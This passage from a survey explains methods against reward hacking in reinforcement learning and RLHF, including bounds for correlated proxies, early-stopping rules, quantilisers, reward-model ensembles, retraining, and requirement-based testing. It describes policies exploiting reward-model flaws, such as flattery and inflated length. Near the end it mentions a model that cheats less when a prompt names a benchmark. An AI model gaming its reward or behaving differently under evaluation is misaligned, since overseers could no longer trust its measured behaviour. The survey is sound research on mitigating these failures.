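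Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy. This gives a sharper bound:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

It is never lower than the first bound, but the two are positive in exactly the same cases, so it doesn't extend the range in which improvement is certain. Policies trained this way had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

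However, Liu, Sun and Zheng found no principled way to set r. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which itself depends on r. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

Both bounds also require that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does. Some trained policies broke this condition, partly because chi-squared over visits has to be estimated by a second network, which learns to tell the two policies' visits apart. Training this network for longer reduced the problem. The paper leaves runs that broke the condition out of its worst-case figures and reports separately how common such behaviour was.

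### When to stop training

Designers can also limit optimisation by stopping training early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping point using the same geometry as Skalse and colleagues, in which policies are points and rewards are directions. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training roughly follows the steepest increase in proxy reward, so inside the solid it moves straight in the proxy's direction. True reward rises along this path as long as the directions of the proxy and true rewards are less than 90° apart. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

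Suppose the true reward points 30° to the left of the proxy, and each face turns the path further to the right.

| Part of the path | Angle to the right of the proxy | Proxy gain per unit distance | True gain per unit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the solid | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| First face | 50° | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Second face | 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 |

The designers can't see the last column. But if they know that the two rewards are at most θ apart, they can stop as soon as

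proxy gain per unit distance < sin θ × (gain per unit distance in the proxy's own direction)

The threshold for 30° is 0.5, so training stops before the second face. If training continued past that point, the reward measured by at least one function within 30° of the proxy would start to fall.

The rule is cautious. If the true reward were 30° to the right of the proxy instead, moving along the second face would have added 0.77 to it per unit distance, and stopping would give that up. The rule also depends on θ being large enough. Designers who believed the angle was at most 15° would use a threshold of 0.26, continue along the second face and lose true reward.

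Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids up to 14 squares wide. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule. The rule prevented all of these falls, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

To apply the rule, designers need an upper limit on the angle and an estimate of the visit counts. For a large system, estimating the counts takes a lot of resources and gives noisy results. Designers could estimate the angle by occasionally measuring the true objective, for example through expert judgement. The correlation bound requires much the same information. It guarantees improvement when the proxy gain divided by √χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). This is the same test with distances weighted by the reference policy's visits,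 where r is the cosine of the angle.

### Sampling from the better answers

A quantiliser needs no estimate of how accurate the proxy is. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2016, and Laidlaw and colleagues list it among the alternatives to their own method. A quantiliser with q = 1% ranks the reference policy's possible answers by proxy score and picks one at random from the top 1%. No answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was before. For any kind of harm, if its cost is never negative,

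expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (expected cost under the reference policy) / q

The example with one exploit in 1,000 shows the trade-off.

| q | Chance of an exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.73 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.33 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.18 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −1.00 |

If each exploit does 1 unit of harm, the reference policy's expected harm is 0.001. The bound on expected harm for q = 1% is therefore 0.1, which equals the chance of an exploit in the table because exploits are at the top of the ranking. Best-of-100 has the same guarantee, since it also can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely as the reference policy does. Its expected true value was 2.17.

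The guarantee relies on the reference policy's expected harm being small, rather than on an assumption about the proxy. If one in a million of its answers did 10 million units of harm, its expected harm would be 10 units, and the bound for q = 1% would be 1,000. The guarantee also weakens quickly if a system quantilises every step of a task separately. With q = 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence could become 10 billion times as likely as under the reference policy. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but the system then needs a way to sample and score them. A quantiliser also can't produce anything the reference policy never would, so a task that needs exceptional answers requires a very small q, which weakens the guarantee.

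### Combining several reward models

Another approach combines several reward models into an ensemble to make the score harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose five models each give an honest answer a score of 2. The table compares this answer with a flawed one that a single model overrates (scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9) and another flawed one that all five overrate.

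| Rule | Honest answer | One model overrates | All models overrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2 | −2.52 | 9 |

The second and third rules reject the answer that fooled one model. No rule rejects the answer that fooled them all.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model to label comparisons, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. With up to 12,500 draws, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the scores did. Final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with single reward models, or about 30% higher when the labels had no noise. Under PPO, the lowest-score and variance rules still needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but a single reward model needed a penalty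 20 times as large.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. They trained reward models from five separately pretrained language models, with five fine-tuning seeds each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the reference policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model.

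Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled their length, and models trained to write factually accurate summaries left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. The members had extrapolated in the same way far from their training data, so the variance between their scores did not reveal the errors.

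Work from 2026 explains these results more exactly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −β × ln(average of e^(−score/β))

where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score. For moderate disagreement, the formula is close to the average minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 1, the answer that fooled one model gets 1.22. The variance rule gave it −2.52, lower than any of the five models did, so that approximation can punish sharp disagreement far too heavily.

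*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy. If the models share a bias, the trained policy instead approaches the best policy for the biased score.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure how much a shared error costs. If the errors of J models have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

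J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one of their tests, four real judges were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that designers can't detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose every judge overrates flattery by 3 points. The scores would be the same if the judges were accurate and flattery really were worth 3 points more. Only an outside check on quality can separate the two cases, but errors in that check look like errors shared by all the judges. Two outside checks with independent errors solve this problem in theory. In the one real task where they tried to certify a limit on the damage, 80 prompts were too few to give a useful limit, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

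The benefit of combining several judges' scores can be modest. In one test, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and at least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems. Choosing answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than using a single judge. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average.

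### Retraining the reward model

When a policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, it also produces examples of that flaw. In the running example, 1,000 answers from the reference policy contain one exploit on average, but 1,000 answers chosen by best-of-100 contain about 95. If people label these answers and engineers retrain the reward model on them, the training data will include many examples of the model's mistake.

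Each round of retraining is likely to gain less than the one before. Suppose the first round removes the flaw but leaves another that affects one answer in 10,000. The highest expected true value rises from 2.17 to 2.86, and reaching it takes about 700 draws instead of 100. If a second round leaves a flaw in one answer in 100,000, the peak rises to 3.45, at about 5,500 draws. The gains also shrink under Gao and colleagues' untested estimate. In the earlier example, the first round would add 0.94 to the gold score, the second 0.55 and the third 0.39. The budget rule from Aouad and colleagues, which grows with log M, doesn't settle this either, because it assumes that designers choose the comparisons before they know anything about the rewards.

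Retraining also works only if the people who label the new answers can recognise the exploit. If an answer only looks right, they will prefer it again, and retraining will strengthen the reward model's mistake. Any harm that occurs while the labels are being collected must be tolerable too. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward. Designers could then retrain before the policy starts to get worse.

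### Testing many requirements instead of one score

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposes replacing the single score with a large collection of specific requirements, each with its own measure of loss, range of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover how closely it follows human driving on ordinary roads, and another might cover collisions when a hazard appears. If these losses were averaged into one score, a car could make up for hitting rare obstacles by imitating people more precisely on wide roads. With thresholds, reducing a loss below its acceptable level brings no further reward, much as in constrained training with component rewards. Designers train the system on some requirements and then test it on others that were not used in training.

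The paper's strongest results are about this testing. Designers draw requirements at random, check the finished system on fresh examples of each, and accept it only if it passes every one. With 120 requirements, 35 examples of each, and losses between 0 and 1, a system that violates more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1 would pass at most 5% of the time. This holds however complicated the system is and however its developers trained it. The test can also reject good systems, because a system that only just meets the thresholds will often fail by chance.

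The guarantee applies to a system that the developers fixed before testing. If they try many versions and keep the one that passes, the winner's curse applies again. The system must also behave in the tests as it does in use, which is doubtful for models like Fable 5.2 that cheat less when a prompt mentions a benchmark. The sample can also miss rare requirements, just as it can miss rare exploits. A requirement that makes up one in 1,000 of the collection has an 11% chance of appearing in a sample of 120. Designers can give serious hazards more weight, but only the hazards they have thought of.

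Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua adapt a technique called boosting to train the system. Each round trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, then raises the weights of the requirements that the model handled worst. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time it runs. They prove that it meets every training requirement on average, provided that some single model could meet them all by a margin and that each round's model is close to the best possible for its weights. With 120 requirements, a margin of 0.1 after training errors and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 25,000 rounds. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the paper reports no experiments. Because the guarantee covers only the average, an individual model in the mixture could still violate a requirement badly.

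The paper does not settle the question in its title, which is when success on the training requirements will extend to new ones. It does offer a way to measure success on new ones by sampling, once designers have a collection of requirements that represents what they want. The collection is still a proxy, because a system can take a shortcut and pass every test if no requirement penalises that shortcut. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could help by proposing requirements and searching for missing ones, but acknowledge that it might share the tested system's blind spots.
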